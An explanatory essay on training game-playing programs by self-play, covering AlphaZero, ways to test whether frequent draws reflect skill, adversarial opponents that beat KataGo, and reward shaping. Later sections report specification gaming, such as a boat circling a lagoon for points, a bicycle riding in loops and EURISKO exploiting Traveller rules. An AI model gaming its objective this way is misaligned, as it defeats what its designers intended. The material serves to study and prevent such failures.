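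A gentler method is to choose better moves more often. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, used a rule of this kind because Go has no dice. The chance of choosing a move with value V is proportional to

e^(V/T),

where T is called the temperature. Suppose three moves have values of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses them 44%, 40% and 16% of the time. At 0.1, it chooses them 73%, 27% and almost 0% of the time, so it still tries both reasonable moves but hardly ever the blunder. Schraudolph and colleagues started with a high temperature, which makes play nearly random, and lowered it during training.

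Their simplest network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public Go program. Tesauro's best backgammon network trained without expert knowledge had needed less than a third as many to reach a strong intermediate level. Training went much faster once they gave the network a structure suited to Go and changed the training strategy. The random moves alone therefore did not make Go as easy to learn as backgammon.

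Results in Othello were more encouraging. Tesauro reports that Jean-François Isabelle trained a network by self-play with added noise, and that it convincingly beat a conventional program of intermediate to advanced strength. Beal and Smith's chess learner, which also made some random moves, found sensible piece values, but those values were all it had to learn, and Beal and Smith did not test it against outside players.

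### How AlphaZero learned chess

By 2017, self-play had produced a chess program stronger than any of these. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with random weights and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) separately. It used the usual scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it counted games that ran too long as draws. Both rules might encourage a learner to settle for draws.

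For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a value, which predicts the result, and a probability for each legal move. To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a path down the tree of possible moves, favoring moves with a high probability, a high average value so far, or few visits. At the end of the path, the network evaluates the new position, or the rules determine the result if the game is over. After the simulations, the program plays a move with a probability proportional to its number of visits.

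Choosing moves in proportion to their visit counts in the search produces variety without many obvious blunders. If three moves receive 500, 250 and 50 visits, the program plays them 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25% of the time. In two games that reach this position, the program plays the same move slightly less than half the time, and after ten such choices the chance that the games are still identical is below one in a thousand. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that a move to which the network gives a low probability still gets some simulations.

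After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error between the actual result z and the prediction v. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match π, each move's share of the search visits. The third penalizes large weights θ, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The second term gives AlphaZero something to learn from a drawn game. If the network predicted a draw throughout, the first term is zero, as it would be for a temporal-difference learner. But suppose the network gave a strong move a probability of 5%, and the search gave it 60% of the visits after finding that it leads to checkmate in some lines. Training then raises the move's probability even if the game ended in a draw. This helps only if the search can tell which moves are better, either by reaching the end of the game in some simulations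 or by using differences in the predicted values.

AlphaZero also dropped the requirement, similar to Pollack and Blair's, that a new version beat the old one before replacing it. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with its best version so far and replaced that version only when a new one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero continually updated a single network, so its training could not stall from failing such a test.

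Silver and colleagues checked for narrow play by tracking how often AlphaZero used each of the 12 most popular human openings during training. AlphaZero discovered all 12 without human games and played each frequently at some stage. It also beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in 100-game matches starting from each opening. Together, these measures are a better check than a win rate against a copy of itself, because they show which openings the program practised and how well it played them against a different program.

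AlphaZero also trained on far more games. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. KnightCap's self-play run had 600 games, and Tesauro's best expert-free network trained on 200,000, less than half a percent of AlphaZero's total. The AlphaZero paper does not report a run without the noise, without the random choice of moves or with fewer games, so it can't show which of these mattered most.

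Two earlier chess programs suggest that self-play could reach a high level without AlphaZero's scale. According to Silver and colleagues, Meep (2009) started from random weights, learned by self-play and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. It learned from every position in its search tree instead of only those on the board, which gave it far more information per game. Alan Blair, who had worked with Pollack on the backgammon experiment, was one of its four authors. Giraffe (2015) used self-play with the same learning rule as KnightCap and played at about the level of an international master. These summaries are brief and second-hand, and in the same passage Silver and colleagues say that KnightCap trained against a strong computer opponent, whereas Baxter and colleagues describe a mixture of people and programs.

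If the summaries are right, either something other than the absence of dice held back KnightCap's self-play, or better features, a larger network and more training could make up for that absence. Chess may still be harder to learn through self-play than backgammon, as the early researchers thought, but AlphaZero learned to win that way even though chess allows draws. In its main match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, lost none and drew the other 72.

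## Testing whether a draw shows skill

Both a program like AlphaZero and a learner that is stuck can draw a high share of their games. To tell them apart, a tester also needs to know how the game should end with perfect play, and how the learner plays against opponents and in positions it didn't encounter in training.

### When a draw is the right result

Like noughts and crosses, checkers is a draw under perfect play, as *Checkers Is Solved* reported in 2007. A checkers learner that draws more often as it trains may therefore be getting better.

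Nobody has solved chess, though most experts expect it to be a draw too. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero separately on normal chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. For each set of rules, the trained program played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. The share of draws rose with thinking time under every set of rules. White's advantage in normal chess also shrank, with its average score, counting a draw as half a point, falling from 51.8% to 50.8%.

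A reader of the study, posting in the forum thread *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, says that 11.8% of normal chess games were decisive at one second and 2.1% at one minute, so 88.2% and 97.9% were draws. For a variant that counts stalemate as a win, the post gives 13.94% and 2.9% decisive games, or 2.4% and 0.8% fewer draws than in normal chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same study, reports the same reductions, so the second-hand figures are probably right.

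The network was the same at both speeds, and only the amount of search changed. This is good evidence that a program can draw more often because it chooses better moves.

More recent figures show the same pattern but are less reliable. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* puts draws at around 65–75% among elite human players and 95% among the top engines, but gives no source for either figure. Human draw rates also depend on how much a draw is worth compared with a win. The paper reports fewer draws than usual in March 2026 tournament games between players rated at least 2700, and attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth much more to the players than a draw.

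If perfect play leads to a draw, every decisive game contains at least one mistake. But a drawn game may also contain mistakes that the opponent did not exploit.

### Two learners that always draw

Suppose one learner always plays crosses and the other always plays noughts. Crosses opens in the centre, noughts replies in a corner, and both play correctly from there, so every game is a draw. The learner playing noughts has never faced any other opening, and the only reply it has learned is a corner.

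A new opponent, playing crosses, opens in the top left corner. The learner replies in the top right, which already loses. Crosses takes the bottom left, and noughts has to block the left column in the middle left. Crosses then takes the bottom right, threatening both the bottom row and the diagonal, and noughts can block only one. The centre is the only reply to a corner opening that avoids a loss, and nothing in the learner's training gave it a reason to play there.

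Exploitability is a measure of this kind of weakness. It is the difference between the score that perfect play guarantees and the score the learner gets against the opponent best suited to beat it:

exploitability = v − min u(learner, opponent).

Here v is the value of the game under perfect play, u is the learner's expected score, and the minimum is over every possible opponent. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, v is 0 in noughts and crosses. The learner scores −1 against an opponent that uses the corner opening, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the worst possible. Its self-play results had suggested an exploitability of 0.

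In a game this small, a tester can calculate exploitability exactly. If the learner always makes the same move in the same position, only the opponent's choices vary. The opponent has at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 ways to play when the learner moves second, and at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 when the learner moves first. Playing out all of these lines, at most 1,329 in total, would reveal every way the opponent can force a loss.

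A learner that holds every opponent to a draw has an exploitability of 0, even if it passes up every chance to win. Because a learner that only avoids losing can score this well, low exploitability needs to go with some evidence of winning. *Learning to Control*, a paper on the game-learning program Hoyle, includes both in its definition of an expert, which wins whenever possible, draws when it can't win, and loses as rarely as the game permits.

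### Playing outside opponents

The simplest test is to play the learner against programs or people that had no part in its training, as Pollack and Blair did with PUBEVAL. This can expose a learner that has adapted only to its copy, and it shows whether the learner beats weaker players. The result depends heavily on which opponents the tester picks.

Even games against a perfect opponent may not expose the weakness in the example. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw with correct play, so a perfect opponent may open in the centre every time, and the learner will draw every game. If the opponent instead chooses at random among equally good moves, it opens in a corner four times in nine, and the chance of ten games without a corner opening is about 0.3%.

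Konen and Bartz-Beielstein (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Games*, built this precaution into a test for noughts and crosses. A learner had to pass three matches, with scores averaged over games on both sides:

- It had to draw both games against a perfect program.
- It had to average better than −0.1 over 200 games against a second perfect program, which chose at random among equally good moves.
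- It had to average more than 0.8 over 200 games against a player that moved at random.

A learner that can draw but not win fails the last requirement, which is demanding because even the perfect program averages no more than about 0.9. A player that moves at random draws about 20% of the games in which it goes first.

Konen and Bartz-Beielstein used the test to compare ways of training a small neural network, repeating each experiment 25 times with new random weights. Most of the methods were evolutionary, meaning they kept the candidates that scored best under some rule.

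| How training scored a player | Runs that passed the test after 100,000 games |
|---|---|
| Correct moves in 48 chosen positions | 50% |
| Results against others in the changing population | 55% |
| Results against one fixed opponent, replaced by the best player so far at each restart | 70% |
| Results against three such opponents, with one replaced at each restart | 96% |
| Results against a fixed perfect opponent | 100% |
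| Temporal-difference learning through self-play | 100% |

With only 25 runs per method, the difference between 50% and 55% is too small to be meaningful, but both figures are far from the last three.

The population-based method failed because of how it kept records. At first nearly every player was weak, so one that was slightly better than the rest beat almost all of them and scored highly. Later players were stronger but scored lower because their rivals were stronger too. The procedure returned the player with the highest score ever recorded, which always came from the first 20 generations or so. A designer can make the same error by picking the best version from a self-play run by its win rate at the time, since each version faced different opponents.

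Players that would have passed the test before a restart often failed it after restarting against a single new opponent, because they had adapted to that opponent and lost what they had learned earlier. Replacing one of three opponents made the change less abrupt.

Self-play did as well as training against a perfect opponent, but it took 10,000 games to reach an 80% success rate instead of 3,000. The self-play learner made many random moves early in training, enough to reach most of the game's 5,890 positions. It also received helpful inputs, such as the number of lines in which each player had one or two pieces and the other player had none. When the network received only the raw board, every method failed within 300,000 games, including training against the perfect opponent. A learner may therefore fail against outsiders because of poor inputs rather than a poor training opponent.

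In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) compared trainers for Hoyle and found that the variety from random moves did not prepare a program reliably, and that a program directing its own training could overlook important situations. The most effective method for learning during competition was "lesson and practice" training, which mixed expert guidance with practice that the program directed itself. Epstein recommended broadly varied experience, with play at many levels, and noted that the variety could come from the game or from the trainer.

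The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because random moves can cover the positions in noughts and crosses but only a tiny fraction of those in a larger game. Epstein's findings concern training, but the same argument applies to choosing opponents for a test. Playing against a random opponent can show that a learner is able to win, but it is unlikely to reveal weaknesses that only a sequence of good moves would expose.

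### How many games a match needs

A match also needs enough games, as Pollack and Blair found with their backgammon networks. If each game ends in a win or a loss and the two sides are about equal, the number of games needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

or 385 games. A match of 100 games gives an interval of about plus or minus 10 points. Narrowing it to 2.5 points would take more than 1,500 games.

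Draws make the average score less variable, but they also shrink the differences that matter. If 90% of games are draws, each worth half a point, 39 games give an interval of roughly plus or minus 5 percentage points. A program that wins 6% of its games, loses 4% and draws the rest scores 51%, and it takes about 960 games to tell that score from 50%. Small differences can be hard to confirm even with 1,000 games under each set of rules. When AlphaZero played at one minute a move, 29 games were decisive with stalemate counted as a win, compared with 21 in normal chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* gives a probability of at least 87% that the rule reduces draws at that speed, compared with at least 99.9% at one second a move.

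These calculations assume that the games are independent, so programs that play without randomness need varied starting positions. Konen and Bartz-Beielstein used 73 starting positions in training, with up to two pieces on the board.

### Comparing moves with solved positions

If a game or part of it has been solved, a tester can check the learner's moves directly, without an opponent to punish the bad ones. Chess has been solved for all positions with up to seven pieces. Databases called endgame tablebases give the result of each of these positions under perfect play and the moves that preserve it.

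Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used these solutions to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method with computing time from volunteers. They tested it on every position with three or four pieces where the choice of move could change the result. They counted any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, as a mistake. They compared a strong network with a weak one that had received 60 updates since its random start, and tested each without search and with a search of 400 simulations.

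| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, weak network alone | Weak, with search | Strong network alone | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

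Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes. With one pawn each, the weak network made a mistake in about one position in ten, and the strong network with search did so in about one in 11,000. A long self-play run therefore brought the program close to perfect play in these endings.

The strong network often played drawn positions more accurately than won ones. With a queen on each side, and without search, it made a mistake in 0.30% of won positions and 0.03% of drawn ones. These rates depend partly on how many of the available moves preserve the result, so the difference does not by itself show that the network had learned to avoid losing better than to win. Even a player choosing at random would make fewer mistakes in positions where most moves preserve the result. The pattern reversed with a queen against a rook, where the network made a mistake in 0.15% of won positions and 2%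 of drawn ones. Only 3.4% of the positions in that ending were draws.

Haque and colleagues also grouped endgame positions by how far away the win or loss was, and found that the network alone made more mistakes in the rarer groups. This may be because self-play seldom reached such positions, but the team did not count how often each group occurred in training.

The test should use the same amount of search as the program will use in play. In one pawn ending, the network's first choice was the winning move, but with searches of up to 1,600 simulations the program picked a king move that only draws. It settled on the winning move from 2,700 simulations onwards.

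A comparison based on a few positions can be misleading, especially if the learner trained on them. Konen and Bartz-Beielstein's first method used 48 positions, about 1% of those in which a player still has to move. The evolving players soon chose correctly in all 48 and had nothing further to learn from them, but half the runs still failed the three-part test. The sample should also include won positions, because a learner that trades down from one drawn position to another makes no mistakes under this definition, however little it knows about winning.

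### Starting from won positions

A learner that draws from the normal start may never reach a winning position, or it may reach one and fail to win from it. To find out which, the tester can start it in winning positions and count how many it wins. The defender should be a perfect player or a strong program, because a copy of the learner may defend so badly that almost any plan works.

Converting a winning position is a harder test than finding one good move. If a program has a 1% chance of throwing away the win on each move, it keeps the win for 30 moves only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), so it could draw about a quarter of such games.

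A program may also preserve the win on every move and never deliver checkmate, like the wandering kings in Samuel's example. Haque and colleagues would have counted no mistakes in such a game because they did not require the fastest win. They left open how often Leela Chess Zero preserves a win while moving further from checkmate, and how often this would lead to a draw under the rule that allows one after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

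Tablebases also help here because they can give the number of ply to checkmate. If a program starts 20 ply from checkmate and is still 20 ply away after 40 ply of play, it is wandering. If the position has become a draw, the program made a mistake that a comparison of moves would also find. Wandering may call for a reward for faster wins, while mistakes call for more practice in the positions where they occur.

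A slow win still passes the test if it comes before the move limit. AlphaZero trained without a discount for later wins, so a late win counted as much as an early one. In the chess variant that let players capture their own pieces, about 1% of those captures removed the program's own queen, and Tomašev and colleagues describe most of these as unnecessary captures in winning positions.

A modest number of games can rule out frequent failures. If a program wins all 60 winning positions it is given, its true failure rate is probably below 5%, because a program that failed 5% of the time would have only a 4.6% chance of winning all 60. This result applies only to positions like those tested. A learner might always win with an extra queen but never manage to gain even a pawn, so the tester should also count how often it gets ahead from the normal start against outside opponents.

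### Training an opponent to beat the learner

The hardest test is to freeze the learner and train a second program rewarded only for beating it. This training searches for weaknesses that tests with a fixed set of programs, people or positions might miss. Freezing the learner also prevents collusion between the two.

The opponent's results give a lower bound on the learner's exploitability. If the opponent wins 65% of games and loses 35%, the learner's average score is −0.30, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. In a game that is even under perfect play, the learner's exploitability is at least 0.30, and a better opponent might reveal more. If the opponent fails to beat the learner, the learner may be sound, or the opponent may have trained too briefly or got stuck itself. Only an exhaustive calculation, like the one for noughts and crosses, can establish whether the learner is sound.

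The best-known results of this kind concern KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human against ordinary opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo could do so even when KataGo searched with up to ten million simulations per move. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned to win in the same way without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman Go programs. The weakness therefore had not shown in KataGo's play against ordinary opponents, and more search did not remove it.

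KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the resulting networks. A newly trained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, which used 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024, the developers added positions from that opponent and another one to the training. A further opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when it used 65,536 simulations per move.

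The opponent, the network and the amount of search all changed between the two percentages, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure progress. Both are lower than the original attack's win rate against a network without the extra training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* interprets this as a sign that the training made attacks harder without eliminating the weakness. A designer who repairs a learner should therefore train a new opponent against the repaired version, because the old opponent only tests whether its own method of winning still works.

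## Rewarding intermediate goals

A learner that scores points only at the end of a game gets one number for all its moves. If a program makes 40 moves and wins, the result doesn't show which moves earned the win, and a few of them may have been mistakes. A beginner may get even less information. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, a learner that chooses at random completes it about once in 1,024 attempts, and all its other attempts score the same.

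Designers therefore often add points for progress, such as capturing a piece or getting closer to a target. This is called reward shaping, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists the complex video game Dota 2 as one of the method's successes. But the added points are a proxy for the intended result, and a learner may find a way to collect them without reaching it.

### Samuel's piece advantage

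Samuel thought a problem suited his kind of learning only if it had a definite final goal and at least one intermediate goal that the designer knew would help or hurt progress toward it. His main intermediate goal in checkers was an advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Smaller terms in the evaluation, such as mobility, were intermediate goals toward gaining that advantage. When the search found no way to win a piece, the program could still improve its position, which would probably lead to captures later.

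The program learned the weights of the smaller terms and could reverse their signs, but it could not change the piece term. Samuel regarded the sign of that term as part of the definition of the task, so a program with the sign reversed would only get better at give-away checkers.

Under his learning rule, the program could not have discovered such an error. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with a later score from searching further ahead. If the score had risen, terms that had counted in the program's favor gained weight. A change in the piece count doubled the size of the adjustment. The smaller terms therefore gained weight largely by predicting gains in pieces. With the sign reversed, they would have gained weight by predicting losses, possibly just as accurately.

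Samuel's piece term scored positions, so a program that captured a piece and then lost one returned to its old score. If a designer instead rewards each capture and subtracts nothing for a lost piece, every even exchange raises both players' scores. In the story of the emptied board, suppose each copy gets 0.1 points per capture. If both capture ten pieces and then draw, each earns 1 point, as much as for a win. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because each exchange adds 0.2 points to the combined score.

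### Bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly

In the best-documented early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

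Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function rewarded circling. The bicycle earned points as it moved towards the goal on one side of the circle and lost none as it moved away on the other. Their diagnosis also suggests penalising movement away from the goal as a fix. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes small circles near the goal, but the original passage puts the circles around the start.

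An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can score more than reaching the goal. A bicycle starts ten steps from the goal and gets +1 for each step towards it, 0 for each step away and 100 for arriving. Riding straight there scores 10 + 100 = 110. A lap of three steps towards the goal and three steps back scores 3, so 37 laps score 111, and the bicycle can keep looping until the training run ends.

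Discounting limits the total reward from endless circling, but may not reduce it below the reward for riding directly to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 101. With γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 501 and the direct ride about 109.

A penalty for each step doesn't necessarily stop a learner from going back and forth to collect bonuses. In Klassen's version of the example, every step loses 1 point, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the learner can still gain unlimited points by repeating them.

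The soccer case has the same structure. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) with the account of a robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Losing contact carried no penalty, so the robot gained a reward with each new touch. If a touch earned 1 point and a goal 100, a robot that touched the ball twice a second would earn 120 points a minute, more than it would for a goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this more cautiously as something a soccer agent "might learn" to do. Ng and colleagues proposed a general fix for such rewards, which is to reward a change in the learner's situation and take the reward back when the change is undone.

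A useful intermediate skill doesn't always need its own reward. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robots that saw only through their own cameras learned to search for the ball without a separate reward for finding it. They also learned to block shots.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

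OpenAI suggested three remedies: having the program imitate human players, letting people rate its behaviour during training, and inferring a sensible goal from many similar games. The post reports no test of these on the boat, but suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough. It also warns that inference from other games can go wrong. If most racing games penalise driving off the road only lightly, a program may wrongly infer that it matters little in every game.

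### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng and colleagues found a form of added reward that never changes which strategy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. In a board game a state is a position. When an action takes the learner from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward, where γ is the learner's discount factor.

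To see the effect, add up F over the first three steps, from s₀ to s₃. Discounting multiplies the second addition by γ and the third by γ², so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

When the discounted extra rewards are added up over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every strategy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best one under the original reward is still the best.

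In the bicycle example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and let γ be 1. A step from distance 10 to distance 9 adds −9 − (−10) = +1, and a step back adds −1. The lap of three steps in and three steps out now adds 3 − 3 = 0. The direct ride adds 0 − (−10) = 10 to the 100 for arriving, for a total of 110 points. A bicycle that circles 50 times first also earns 110 points, so circling gains nothing.

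The same is true of Klassen's version. With a potential that rises by 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a step back earns −3 − 1 = −4. Together the two steps lose 2 points, the same as two wasted steps did before the designer added any extra reward.

With γ below 1, the additions and subtractions in a single lap do not cancel exactly. At γ = 0.99, the step from distance 10 to 9 adds 1.09 and the step back subtracts 0.90. But the discounted total from endless circling never exceeds 10, which is also the total for a ride to the goal.

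Klassen also sets out a proof that compares the individual actions in each state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total if the learner takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

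Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. The value of each action in the new task is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the ranking of those actions doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to every strategy, so a strategy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short.

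Ng and colleagues also proved that any reward change without this form can make a worse strategy look best in some task, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant. Other bonuses can still be safe in a particular task, and a designer who knows the task may be able to show that one is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that leave the best strategies unchanged in a given task.

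### Conditions, and the end of the game

The theorem requires Φ to depend on the state alone. If the designer wants to reward a sequence of subgoals, the state has to record which ones the learner has reached. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the learner had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. As Klassen presents it, one potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals the learner has completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed. If t is 40, Φ is −36 before the first flag and −28 after it, so each flag adds 8 points. The learner can't collect the same flag twice, because the state shows that it already has it.

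A similar potential could have worked in the boat race if finishing had carried its own reward. If the potential rose with the number of different targets the boat had hit, the boat would be rewarded once for each target and get nothing for hitting the same target when it reappeared.

When γ = 1, Klassen also requires every strategy to eventually reach an end state, after which there are no more rewards. Chess violates this condition unless a move limit or repetition rule stops a program from shuffling its pieces forever.

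Φ must also be 0 when the game ends. Over a game of T moves, the added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ(s_T) isn't 0, the first term becomes part of the score, and the learner can change it by influencing how long the game lasts and how it finishes.

Suppose a checkers designer sets Φ to 0.1 times the program's lead in pieces, with γ = 1 and the usual scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that draws while three pieces ahead collects 0.3 extra points. An attack that wins 60% of the time, loses 40% and ends with pieces level is worth 0.2. The attack is better than a draw worth 0, but the leftover 0.3 makes the draw score higher.

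Setting Φ to 0 at the end removes the 0.3 on the last move, and the draw is again worth 0. This only takes back what the program received earlier, so it does not penalize being ahead. Likewise, a program that draws while three pieces behind gets back the 0.3 it lost earlier. The designer must also set Φ to 0 when a move limit ends the game, or the program will be rewarded for holding extra pieces at the cut-off.

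With this potential, an even exchange adds 0.1 and then takes away 0.1. Two copies can still empty the board, but they no longer get any reward for it. The game also remains zero-sum, because one side's gain from a capture is the other's loss.

### Problems that shaping can't fix

The theorem covers a single learner in an unchanging environment. A game fits that description if the opponent's strategy is fixed, so adding a potential doesn't change the best response to any given opponent. A pair of strategies in equilibrium therefore stays in equilibrium when the designer adds the potential to both players' rewards. In the example where two unskilled copies hold because attacking is worse by 0.2, it remains worse by 0.2 however the designer scores attacking positions. A potential also can't make a draw less attractive, so the designer has to change the value of the draw itself to do that.

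A potential can still change how fast a program learns and what it tries first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential makes the same updates as one that has no potential but starts its table of values from Φ. KnightCap learned much faster from sensible piece values than from equal ones, which suggests how much good starting values can help, although its evaluation was a formula and not a table.

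Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the learner would then start with the right answer. In practice, the designer has to estimate that value. In a simpler grid test, the learner lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The estimate for each state was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. On a ten-by-ten grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, 18 steps apart, the starting corner gets −22.5.

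A bad estimate can keep a learner from ever finding the best strategy. Suppose a program can move to position A, which leads to a draw worth 0, or position B, which leads to a win worth 1. The designer wrongly gives A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. By Wiewiora's result, the program behaves as if its table started with those values. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to A lowers its value by a tenth, to 0.61 after 20 visits and 0.03 after 50, but it always stays above 0, the value of B. A program that always picks the higher value therefore never tries B and draws every game, although moving to B is still the best strategy under the shaped reward.

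Occasional random moves would solve this problem, since one visit to B would raise its value to 0.1. But in a long game the program may need many correct moves in a row to reach a win, and the theorem gives no bound on how long that will take.

The benefit in speed can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster but were much less sensitive to scaling. This is expected in theory, because a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and leaves the best strategy unchanged, whereas a bonus for touching the ball multiplied by ten may be worth more than a goal.

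By the same theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best strategy under the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. DeepMind (2020) presents the boat race as a case of shaping that changed the best strategy because the reward for hitting targets was not potential-based. But by OpenAI's account, those points were the game's normal score, which the researchers used because they thought it measured racing. If the score is the original reward, circling in the lagoon may well be the best strategy, and potential-based shaping would not change that. The designer would have to start with a reward for finishing the race.

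A stated reward that nearly matches the intended one may not be safe either. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if switching strategies can never raise one while lowering the other. It proves that when the learner can use any strategy, including ones that mix actions at random, two rewards that rank strategies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives the learner nothing to pursue, so a designer who allows any strategy can't rely on an imperfect objective being harmless. Unhackable pairs in which neither reward is constant do exist if the learner can choose only among a limited set of strategies.

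## Early programs that exploited their rules, simulators or scoring

The boat that circled a lagoon for points exploited a badly chosen score. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Other early programs exploited flaws in a game's rules, a physics simulator, an opponent's code or a set of training examples. The fix depends on where the flaw is, so a better score won't help if the simulator lets a creature gain energy from nothing.

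The evidence for these stories also varies. Some come from papers the programmers wrote soon afterwards, some from what participants recalled decades later, and one from a retelling whose source has not been traced.

### EURISKO and the Traveller fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on ships, and the rules filled more than 100 pages.

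In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes entering 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO altered the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned those differences into design rules, tested them on past battles or new fleets, and used the rules that passed to guide later changes.

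This was close to self-play, since each new fleet was tested against the previous one and a few older ones. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO kept all three with lower ratings and tried a very different design next. It could not try every design, because a single ship with about 50 parameters and ten values for each has about 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. The game's publishers had also found this design to be best in their own computer model. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

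Some of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship fought on as before.

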